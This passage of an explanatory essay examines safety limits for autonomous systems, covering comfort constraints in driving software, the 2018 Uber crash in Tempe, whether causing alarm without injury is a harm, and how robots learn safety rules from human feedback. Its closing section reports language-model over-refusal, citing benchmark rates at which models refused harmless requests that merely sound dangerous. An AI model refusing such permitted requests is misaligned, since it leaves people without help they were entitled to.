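
The researchers then built the comfort limits into the controls, so that the software could only choose movements within them. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so at twice the speed the car may turn its wheels only about a quarter as far. If a program reduces every steering command beyond the limit to the limit itself, many of the 91 steering choices become identical at high speed, and the software loses fine control. The researchers instead recalculate the permitted range at every step and spread all 91 choices across it.

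They tested the software on 10,000 traffic situations that it had not seen in training:

| Comfort limit | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive profile | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal profile | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The collision rate more than tripled under the aggressive profile. The rates are per simulated vehicle over about nine seconds and are far higher than on real roads, so they are useful only for comparing the versions.

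Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue against concluding that comfort limits cause crashes. In their view, the 0.48% figure reflected what the simulator allowed, not how well the software drove. This is convincing for the most extreme maneuvers, because a real car almost certainly can't produce 46 times the jerk of an aggressive human driver. The software was avoiding crashes in the simulator with maneuvers that would be impossible on the road. The comfort limit ruled these out, which made the safety measure more accurate.

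That can't be the whole explanation, because the limits also ruled out some hard braking and swerving that a real car could have used to avoid a crash. The researchers say the comfort profiles are well inside what a car can physically do. The study did not test a car limited only by its tires and brakes, but the collision rate for such a car would probably be between 0.48% and 1.65%.

Collisions rose from 1.65% under the aggressive profile to 2.27% under the normal one. Impossible maneuvers cannot explain this increase, because human drivers do brake and steer as hard as the aggressive profile allows. The stricter comfort limit made the simulated cars less safe, with over a third more collisions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues accept that passenger comfort restricts how well a car can react to danger, and they suggest a looser profile where a wider margin is needed.

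The paper's new method contributed little to these differences. Capping commands at the limit gave almost the same collision rate as the new method under the aggressive profile (1.68%) and a slightly lower one under the normal profile (2.12%).

The limits also did not make the ride gentle. With the aggressive profile, the software spent about 74% of its steps braking or accelerating harder than the normal profile allows, because driving right up to the limit carried no penalty. A constraint can rule out the worst jolts, but the reward would also have to encourage comfort for passengers to get a pleasant ride.

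### The crash in Tempe

Limits on braking also played a part when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The woman it hit was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

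| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and does not predict that she will enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking. |
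| 0.2 | The suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software suppressed braking because Uber had defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards and the car could still avoid a crash within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it only sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

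The limit on jerk mattered as well as the suppression. If braking builds up from zero at a constant jerk *j*, the speed lost after *t* seconds is

$$\Delta v=\tfrac{1}{2}\,j\,t^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\times 1.2^2=3.6\ \text{m/s}$$

Uber's software limited jerk to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach braking of 7 m/s². Only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognized the emergency, so even immediate braking would have slowed the car by only about 3.6 m/s (8 mph). The car was travelling at 43 mph and would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, or slightly less because it was already slowing for a planned turn. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With braking still capped at 7 m/s², the higher limit would have doubled the reduction in speed to about 7.2 m/s.

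Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with its own emergency braking system. Uber's software switched this off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, running 20 versions that slightly varied the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for the woman to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

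It is unclear whether Uber suppressed the braking for comfort. The company told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would perform extreme maneuvers to avoid a hazard that wasn't there. Press reports later in 2018, which relied on company insiders, said that Uber had also wanted a smoother ride. The NTSB report does not make that claim or describe the two thresholds as comfort limits. The jerk threshold equals the highest value in the cruise-control standard, but that could be a coincidence.

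Fear of false alarms is also partly a concern about physical safety, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. It accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, but concludes that Uber's design left too few other protections.

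The main protection was the operator, and the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a cell phone. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down toward the phone 23 times, and looked up for the last time about one second before impact. Uber had relied on the operator to react when its software held back, but had not made sure that the operator was paying attention.

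Uber removed the suppression after the crash and programmed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

Recognizing the pedestrian earlier would have made more difference than any change to the limits. The software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Stopping would not have required violent braking, because a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in about 42 m without exceeding 7 m/s² of deceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk, and the Uber car was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact.

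## Whether alarm without injury is itself a harm

The pedestrian in Tempe was clearly harmed. It is less clear that a reader who flinches at the frying pan is harmed, because the pan could not have touched them. If causing the flinch still harms or wrongs the reader, designers have a reason to penalize it even when the flinch is not evidence of danger.

### The argument for counting alarm

The case for treating alarm as a violation has three premises and a conclusion:

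1. Fear and chronic stress are bad for people.
2. The machine causes them.
3. People may refuse to put up with being frightened in their own space.
4. So whoever runs a machine that alarms people there wrongs them, even if it injures no one.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it covers both a moment of fear, which is unpleasant, and months of stress, which can make somebody ill. The ISO definitions of harm already include damage to health, such as illness, so only fear that doesn't cause illness needs a separate argument.

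The second premise is true in the ordinary sense that the reader would not have flinched without the pan. But the reaction also depends on the person, and another reader might not have looked up. It is easier to hold the robot's makers responsible when most people would react the same way.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because people often cause each other distress without doing anything wrong. Someone who opens a new bakery may keep the owner of the old one awake with worry, but the new baker has not wronged anyone. The reader with the book has a better complaint than the old baker, because they are at home and never agreed to what alarmed them. That reasoning is persuasive for a living room but much less so for a public sidewalk, where nobody can insist on never being startled.

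The law has long accepted that one person can wrong another by frightening them without touching them. In English and American law, intentionally making someone expect immediate harmful or offensive contact is a tort, or civil wrong, called assault. The contact itself is a separate tort, battery. In an English case from the 1340s, a man struck at a tavern keeper's wife with a hatchet and missed, and the court still awarded damages. Pointing an unloaded gun at someone who believes it is loaded can also be an assault.

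The unloaded gun and the pan both cause alarm without danger. But assault requires intent, and the robot's designers only wanted the pan in the sink. It also requires the victim to expect contact, so someone who merely jumps at a sudden noise has no claim. Many American courts are stricter still about fright caused by carelessness, and compensate it only if the victim was in real physical danger or became ill. Neither is true of the reader. Assault therefore supports the view that alarm without injury can be a wrong, but not that it usually is one.

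### Psychological stress in European machinery law

European machinery law does not require intent. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its section on ergonomics requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them "to the minimum possible". They must also avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, as the quiz robot did when it demanded an answer every second and a half. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy must tell operators what they are about to do and why.

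A separate section, on moving parts, mentions psychological stress from interacting with the machine. Manufacturers have to adapt how they prevent this stress to spaces that people and machines share, even if they do not work together.

Taken literally, "the minimum possible" is a demanding standard. Suppose the pan robot worked in a restaurant and the person it startled was its operator. Going through the hall would eliminate the flinches but add 40 seconds to each trip. If that detour counts as possible, the robot would have to take it every time.

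A manufacturer could answer that the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and that its design requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. On this reading, the requirements wouldn't cover a flinch that doesn't make anyone ill. But the regulation lists stress alongside discomfort and fatigue, which usually aren't injuries either, so the lawmakers probably had more than illness in mind.

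Neither section sets a numerical limit on stress. *Signed, sealed, delivered*, published by the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, states that the standards implementing the regulation are meant to address psychological stress and cognitive workload, so they may include some figures. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. They are concerned about a 2026 amendment that removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

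The regulation would probably not help the reader at home. An operator is someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, and the reader does none of these. The section on shared spaces also covers people who are not operators, but the regulation excludes many household appliances, which may include a kitchen robot. It also excludes most motor vehicles, so it does not cover a frightened passenger in a robotaxi.

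### Fear of something harmless

The best-known thought experiment on the other side, *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992), imagines a town of 1,000 adults who all believe that a natural substance in their drinking water may cause cancer. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors have tested the substance and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and skillfully, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asks how large the annual benefit of removing the substance would be.

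Economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which here is a million dollars a year. But the treatment system would prevent no cancers, which suggests a benefit of zero. Portney does not say which figure is right and invites readers to send in their own answers.

Someone who thinks that only injury matters will choose zero, because the director could save lives by spending the same money on vaccines or safer roads. On this view, a robot that takes a longer route to avoid making someone flinch is similarly wasting time.

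This leaves out the residents' fear, which is real and which the treatment system would relieve. Still, the relief is probably worth less than a million dollars, because the residents mainly want to avoid cancer. Suppose each would pay 900 dollars a year to avoid the cancer they believe in and 100 dollars to stop worrying. The system provides only the relief, so it is worth 100,000 dollars a year. If relief were all that mattered, a dummy treatment plant that did nothing to the water would be just as good until somebody found out. But most residents would be furious about it, because they were trying to buy safer water.

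In one respect, the pan example supports counting alarm as a harm more than the water example does. The residents are afraid because they believe something false, and they would presumably stop worrying if they believed the assessors. The reader may flinch even while knowing that the arm cannot reach the chair. Better information would not help much, so the designers would have to change how the robot moves.

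Portney then changes the story so that the substance comes from a company's pollution and somebody sues. A person who valued removing it at a million dollars could consistently refuse to make the company pay a million dollars a year in damages. The town may have good reason to spend money on calming people even if nobody has wronged them. A robot's designers could likewise penalize flinches, as a soft constraint, without accepting that each flinch violates the rights of the person who flinched.

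### The residents near Three Mile Island

American courts had to decide a dispute of this kind after a serious accident in March 1979 at a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, though it turned out that no dangerous radiation had escaped. The plant's second reactor was already shut down for refueling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept it shut. When its owner wanted to restart it, a group of local residents, People Against Nuclear Energy, objected that this would cause severe psychological distress. They said that people nearby already suffered from anxiety, a sense of helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers.

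The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982), an appeals court held that these effects included residents' distress because psychological health deserves the same recognition as any other part of health. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al.* (1983).

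All the parties agreed that human health may include psychological health. But the Court held that the statute concerns the physical environment, and that an effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change. The Commission had considered the warm water and low-level radiation that restarting the reactor would release, as well as the chance and possible consequences of an accident. The residents' distress, however, came from their perception of a risk, and because a risk is not yet a physical event, the Court decided that the causal chain was too long.

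The ruling does not show that fear is harmless. The Court accepted that stress from living with a risk can seriously damage health. It also said that if hospital regulations were so strict that they forced hospitals to close and caused many deaths, those deaths would not be "environmental effects". An effect can therefore be a terrible harm and still fall outside this statute. Dougherty (1983), in a law journal article about how the statute treats health, accepts the result but thinks the opinion leaves several questions unresolved.

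The Court's practical argument matters more for robots. The Court said agencies would find it extraordinarily difficult to tell genuine psychological damage from disagreement with a policy. People who had sued over a jail or low-income housing in their neighborhood could also have claimed that fear of crime, or dislike of the occupants, was making them ill. A robot company that counted every complaint of fear as a harm would have the same trouble telling people the robot frightens from people who object to robots or to the company.

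In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan distinguished distress caused by perceiving a risk from distress caused by the "direct sensory impact" of a physical change. Flinching when a robot moves a pan quickly past is closer to the second kind, while worrying that the robot might malfunction next year is the first. Designers can reduce the flinching by slowing the robot down, but that would do little for the worry.

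### Prejudice, familiarity and manufactured fear

One objection to counting alarm as a violation is that fear can rest on prejudice, as the neighbors of the low-income housing illustrate. A prejudiced person could then restrict what others do by being afraid of them, and this problem extends well beyond environmental law. The reply is that some fears deserve no weight because of the reasons behind them, which supports asking why somebody is alarmed rather than ignoring alarm.

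Fear may also fade as people get used to a machine, in which case penalizing that fear would solve a problem that would have gone away anyway. The experiments on familiarity gave mixed results, and even where fear fades, people are still afraid for the first weeks. In a hospital lobby, new visitors arrive every day, and most of them never have time to get used to the machine.

People can also create fear deliberately or pretend to feel it. In the driving simulator, a false warning made an identical ride feel more aggressive to one participant. A taxi company could similarly frighten a city with an advertising campaign about killer robotaxis, then cite the public's alarm as a reason to ban its competitors.

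People can fake injuries as well as alarm, and courts still compensate people who hurt their backs. Researchers can make faked alarm less useful by measuring how people react to the robot in person instead of asking how they feel about it in general. Treating alarm as a soft constraint also helps, because someone who fakes it can then slow a robot down but cannot stop it from doing something important.

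### Harm, offense and misalignment

These replies suggest that alarm matters in some cases and not in others, which neither side's simple rule allows for. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's category of "offense" might suit it. *Harm to Others* (1984) defines a harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as their health, property or ability to carry out their plans. *Offense to Others* (1985) uses "offense" for unpleasant mental states that someone wrongfully causes in another person, including fear and anxiety as well as disgust. In one example, a bus passenger plays menacingly with a realistic toy grenade and a rubber knife. The other passengers are frightened but not in danger, and they may well leave the bus no worse off than when they boarded.

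Feinberg thought the state may sometimes prohibit offensive behavior, but only after weighing how serious the offense is against how reasonable the behavior is. An offense is more serious if it is intense, lasts a long time or is hard to avoid. It counts for less if people knowingly exposed themselves to it, or if only someone unusually sensitive would mind. The behavior is more reasonable if it matters a great deal to the person doing it or to society, and less reasonable if that person could easily do it elsewhere or does it out of spite.

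In the pan example, the flinch lasts a second, but the reader did not invite it and cannot easily avoid it. The robot saves 15 seconds by passing at normal speed instead of slowly. Both considerations are minor, and nobody would pass a law about such a case. But Feinberg was asking when the state may punish people, which requires a much stronger reason than a designer needs to slow a robot down.

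Offense can turn into harm. If someone starts avoiding the kitchen whenever the robot is working, fear is interfering with how they live. By Feinberg's definition that is a harm, provided that the people responsible for the robot are at fault. Designers who want to know whether alarm has become serious should therefore check whether people have changed their habits, as well as whether they flinch.

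Some of Feinberg's considerations apply to injuries too. The European Parliament and Council's criteria for the Commission to judge the risk of a type of machine include the severity of the harm and whether it is reversible, the number of people affected, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they can avoid it. They do not include whether people consented or why they object. That makes sense for injuries, because a crushed finger is just as bad whatever the injured person thinks of the machine. But how much a fear should count depends on the reasons for it, which is perhaps the best argument for keeping fear in a separate category.

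Sinha and colleagues also separate alarm from injury. They divide the safety risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Contextual hazards include physical ones, such as collisions, and semantic ones, such as the uncut blueberry, where the danger depends on what things are and what people will do with them. Misalignment means a robot's behavior violates the values of the people it affects, or of society, even though its user means no harm. Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot.

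A robot that feels unsafe without causing a hazard, like the pan robot, has a problem of perceived safety, which counts as a form of misalignment. Sinha and colleagues suggest that people may feel unsafe because they could not predict how the robot would respond to a command, or because its inner workings are opaque and complex. Rude gestures and remarks also count as misalignment, but they belong to a separate group called content safety, which includes the quiz robot that belittled people's answers.

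This classification resembles Feinberg's, with hazards corresponding roughly to harm, and perceived safety and content safety to offense. But Sinha and colleagues do not offer it as a moral argument or say how much delay or expense is worth accepting to avoid making someone flinch. They still call alarm a safety risk, so someone who agrees with them could treat it as a safety problem without treating it as a hazard.

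Lasota and colleagues, by contrast, count psychological effects as harm. The difference matters most when the effects are severe. If a robot's sudden movements give somebody an anxiety disorder, the robot has damaged their health without touching them. Putting that under perceived safety would group it with finding a robot a bit creepy. Designers who use the taxonomy would do better to treat alarm that makes people ill as a hazard.

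### Four test cases

In November 2026, visitors coming up an escalator at Jiangsu Province Hospital in China faced a lifelike humanoid robot with long dark hair, a white medical uniform and a drooping head. The robot was there to answer patients' questions, and its head hung down when it was on standby, according to Xi (2026) in *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗*, a China Youth Daily commentary on whether such a robot belongs in a hospital. Somebody complained on 25 November that it looked terrifying, and the hospital removed it the next day.

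If only injury counts, the hospital had nothing to fix, because a robot on standby in a lobby would not hurt anyone. The hospital was right to remove the robot if all alarm counts, but an ambulance siren outside the same hospital also startles people, and nobody thinks the ambulance should drive without one. Feinberg's approach favors doing something, because visitors had not agreed to see the robot and could hardly avoid it when they stepped off the escalator. Xi adds that people in a hospital are already tense, and that simpler robots can answer questions just as well. So there was little reason to leave this robot where it was, though the hospital could perhaps have turned it to face another way or kept its head up instead.

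Suppose a delivery robot reaches from behind across the bed of a patient who once lost two fingers in a factory press. Most patients would barely notice, but this one panics and relives the accident for hours. Feinberg would give less weight to such an unusual reaction. That is reasonable on a street, where designers cannot plan for every stranger's history, but the hospital has the patient's records and is responsible for their recovery. If the patient can't sleep or refuses treatment because of the robot, the fear has become a harm. The hospital could have the robot approach from the front and announce itself, which would take a few seconds.

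Experiments on perceived safety may not reveal this problem. The delivery-robot study, for instance, excluded people who had had traumatic experiences with robots, so a movement that reassured its participants might still terrify this patient.

Suppose a packer works beside a robot arm that swings past every 40 seconds, or 720 times in an eight-hour shift. If one swing in 50 startles the packer, that makes about 14 flinches a day. Each is as brief as the reader's flinch at the pan, but the packer may spend the time between them waiting for the next. The arm can keep the required protective distance throughout and still be close enough to cause mental strain.

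The packer agreed to the job, but that is weak consent if they cannot afford to leave it. They also can't move away from the arm without stopping work. Even someone who thinks a single flinch is trivial should therefore take this case seriously. The Machinery Regulation clearly applies to it, and the employer could help by slowing the arm, giving the packer more room, or letting the packer start each swing.

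Suppose a man eats lunch in a café with the help of a robot arm on his wheelchair. A woman at the next table finds the arm frightening, although it cannot reach her, and asks the staff to make him switch it off. If all alarm is a violation, he has to stop eating or leave. That is clearly wrong, because he needs the arm to eat and she can look away or change tables.

It also matters why she is afraid of the robot arm feeding the man. If the same arm would not bother her when it poured coffee behind the counter, her fear is about the man, and it deserves no more weight than the neighbors' dislike of low-income tenants. If the arm behind the counter would frighten her just as much, she may be sincere and unprejudiced, but he still has the stronger claim, because a robot that slowed down for every uneasy stranger would make him eat slowly in any crowded room for the sake of other people's comfort.

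The same reasoning applies to someone who is uneasy about another person's powered prosthetic hand. But if the wearer is afraid of how hard or how suddenly the hand grips, their alarm should count for a great deal, because they have to live with it all day. The wearer is also the one who gives up speed or strength if the hand is adjusted, so they should be able to choose a slower or weaker setting without proving that the old one was dangerous.

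## What a system learns when people label behavior unsafe

Designers can give people's alarm the weight it deserves only if they can distinguish it from danger in the data. A robot that learns constraints from people has only their behavior to learn from. People may demonstrate a task, mark clips as unsafe, push the robot aside, tell it to keep away, or stop it, and each learning method relies on an assumption about what they mean.

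### What the expert avoided

Methods that learn from demonstrations assume that an expert does the task as well as the rules allow, so a rule must forbid any better way that the expert passes up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table.

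Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. In a simple version, the expert picks a path τ with a probability that rises with its reward *R*, but only among the paths that the constraint *C* allows:

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{allowed by}\ C}e^{R(\tau')}}$$

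Suppose a person carries a frying pan to the sink five times, always through the hall. That route takes 60 seconds, while the two routes past a chair where someone is reading take 20 and 35. If the reward falls by one point for every 20 seconds, a person free to use any route would choose the hall about 8% of the time, and five times in a row about four times in a million. If a rule forbids passing the chair, the hall is the only route left, so the person would choose it every time. A robot learning from these trips therefore learns the rule. But the person may have taken the hall only to avoid startling the reader, and the robot learns the same rule as it would if the pan could have hit them.

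Other rules would explain the five trips equally well, such as one against carrying pans through the living room. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers look for the smallest set that does. Kim and colleagues warn that these methods still typically forbid everything the expert did not do, and they use demonstrations of several tasks to reduce the problem. For example, if the person walks past the chair while carrying laundry, the rule can't be against walking past the chair.

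*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that deliberately treats unseen behavior as unsafe. With this method, the researchers don't need to know what the expert was trying to achieve. But a robot that has only seen people use the hall will never go past the chair, even when the chair is empty.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraints that all experts share from each expert's own preferences. This may not separate danger from alarm, even though people differ in what frightens them. Most people dislike a large object moving quickly toward them, though it may be harmless, and a whole group may serve uncut blueberries because nobody in it knows they are a choking hazard.

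### Labels, corrections and instructions

To label behavior unsafe, a person only has to mark the clips or moments that look wrong. Designers assume that a mark means the robot was in a state it should avoid. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, point out that such methods also assume that people understand the dangers, and that people may give incorrect safety signals, by mistake or to mislead the robot. Even an honest person can give the wrong label, like the guest who thinks the robot is being careful with the blueberry.

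A person can also correct the robot while it is moving. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, people press a key or push the robot's arm, and only the direction counts. The robot chooses the motion ξ that minimizes

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

Here *J* is the cost of the task, and γ sets how much the safety term matters. The constraint *g* has unknown weights θ. It is negative in the safe region and zero at the boundary, so the penalty grows without limit as the robot approaches the boundary. Xie and colleagues assume that a person's correction points, on average, toward a lower *B* as that person would calculate it. They also assume that the person acts before the robot leaves the safe region and cares more about safety as the robot nears the boundary.

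Each correction rules out every combination of weights that would make it a step in the wrong direction. With *r* unknown weights, it removes at least 1/*r* of the remaining possibilities by volume, so with two weights it removes at least half.

In the user study, 15 people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in both games, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections. Trials failed mainly because people corrected in the wrong direction. The drone learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were higher than the gate and it rarely came near the bottom edge.

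Xie and colleagues want robots to adapt to what each person perceives as safe. In one of their examples, some diners will let a restaurant robot come within a foot or two, while others want it farther away. Their method can detect when no constraint of the assumed form fits a person's corrections, but not when the corrections come from fear, because a fear-driven rule such as "keep the pan 2 m from the chair" is still a valid mathematical constraint.

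Instructions in ordinary language could include the reason. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person can tell a robot to avoid an area behind caution tape or a coffee spill. A model that handles both images and text draws boxes around the matching things in the camera image, and the robot adds the floor under those boxes to the places it must not enter. The designers assume that the words name a forbidden place, so the reason is lost again. "Keep away from the reader, you might hit her" and "keep away from the reader, you make her jump" would probably produce the same box.

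Vague wording can also make a robot treat too large an area as off-limits. When Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, it marked an area 0.83 times the true size. When they called the same corner an "exercise station", it marked about four times the true area, covering most of the room.

### Learning from a stop button

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot's runs and stop any that become unsafe. They treat the last state before the stop as unsafe, and runs that nobody stopped as safe. A person may stop a run early, when a collision merely seems imminent, and the robot then learns to be equally cautious.

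Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose the person has stopped 25 runs. For each of the 25 final states, the researchers calculate the distance to the most similar of the other 24. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and use the *k*-th as the threshold, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

*N* is the number of stopped runs, ε is the share of misses that the designers will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With *N* = 25 and ε = 0.2, *k* is 21. The robot then warns whenever its state is within that distance of any of the 25 states at which the person stopped it. This works because the next state at which the person would stop it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so it falls within the threshold at least 21 times in 26, or 81% of the time. In most of their tests, the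 researchers also account for how close the robot is to known safe states, which reduces false alarms.

The method guarantees that, on average, the system fails to warn in at most a share ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. The guarantee holds even with few examples, but with 25 stops, ε can't be lower than 1/26, or about 4%. It also holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. When the researchers left one group of obstacles out of the training flights, the system missed many more of the collisions with those obstacles.

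Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that crashed in 52% of its flights because it had no information about where the obstacles were. Here collisions served as the labels. Whenever the drone's plan triggered a warning, it steered toward a past safe flight. With ε = 0.1, this cut the collision rate to 14% in 50 flights. Blocking the drone from entering the suspected region cut the rate only to 32%, because the drone then crashed near the corners of the obstacles, just outside that region.

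For tests with a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for reasons such as the drone passing too close above a table or going through a ladder. In 30 real flights afterwards, the modified drone flew higher above the table and kept out of the ladder. Feldman and colleagues say that the stops reflect how subjective safety judgements are. Another viewer might have let some of the low passes over the table continue.

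The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the person who watched, not injuries. If that person would never stop a robot from handing over an uncut blueberry, the system can meet the guarantee without ever warning about one. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either, since a system that warned constantly would also meet it.

When two people label the runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether the region learned from one person's labels covers the other's stops. If it does not, the designers can make the robot avoid both regions. This check can reveal that one person is more nervous than the other, but not that both have overlooked the same hazard.

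### Danger and alarm in one label

All five kinds of signal can come from danger or from alarm. A simple model of a rater shows why this matters. Let *d* be 1 if a clip shows something dangerous and 0 if it does not, and let *a* be 1 if the clip alarms the rater and 0 if it does not. The probability *P* that the rater marks the clip "unsafe" rises with both:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_d\,d+\beta_a\,a$$

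Suppose again that the training data contain only clips like the knife and the towels, and that raters mark 95% of the knife clips and 5% of the towel clips as unsafe. These figures set β<sub>0</sub> at about −2.9 and the sum β<sub>d</sub> + β<sub>a</sub> at about 5.9. They don't determine how the 5.9 is split between danger and alarm, and the predictions for the pan and the blueberry depend on that split.

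| What the 5.9 is due to | Knife | Towels | Pan | Blueberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only danger | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Half danger, half alarm | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Only alarm | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Even a million more clips of knives and towels would not help choose between these three versions. A real system works from images or sensor readings rather than from *d* and *a*, but it has the same problem. If everything dangerous in its data is also fast and close, it may learn to avoid whatever is fast and close.

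To separate the effects of danger and alarm, designers need enough clips in which the two differ, like the pan and the blueberry. If danger and alarm have a correlation of 0.95, an ordinary linear regression requires about ten times as many clips to estimate each effect with the same precision as if they were uncorrelated.

Designers can also make such clips on purpose. Tsai and colleagues propose paired tests in which only the danger changes. For example, the lamp's cord is caught on the glass pitcher in one test and free in the other. To change only how alarming the clip is, designers could film the pan passing the chair at the same distance, once with a loud motor and once with a quiet one.

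Designers could ask raters separately whether the behavior in each clip could injure somebody and whether it would make them uneasy. This would help with the pan, but not with the blueberry if the raters don't know that small children can choke on one, because they would answer no to both questions. Designers therefore also need a measure of danger that doesn't come from the same raters, such as the reach of the arm or the opinion of somebody who knows what small children choke on.

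### A hundred clips

Suppose designers measure the physical danger in 100 clips and find that 10 are dangerous. Raters flag 4 of those as unsafe, along with 18 harmless ones.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

A system that copied these raters perfectly would score 100% on a test of agreement with them but catch only 40% of the dangers. Of the 22 clips it flagged, 18 (82%) would be harmless. It would classify 76 clips correctly, while a system that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly but catch no dangers.

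More raters would correct random mistakes but not shared ones. If the six missed dangers all resemble the blueberry and the 18 false alarms all resemble the pan, a thousand raters would probably produce much the same table. A conformal guarantee would not solve the problem either, because with ε = 0.1 a warning system could still miss about two of the 22 flagged clips. If both were dangerous, it would catch only two of the ten dangers.

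### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Similarly, language models trained to refuse harmful requests often learn to refuse requests that merely sound harmful. Researchers call this exaggerated refusal or over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

Two sets of test prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, made the problem easier to measure. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, while OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both in a study of 21 models that anyone can download. These models are older and mostly much smaller than today's leading ones. Their results on OR-Bench include:

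| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

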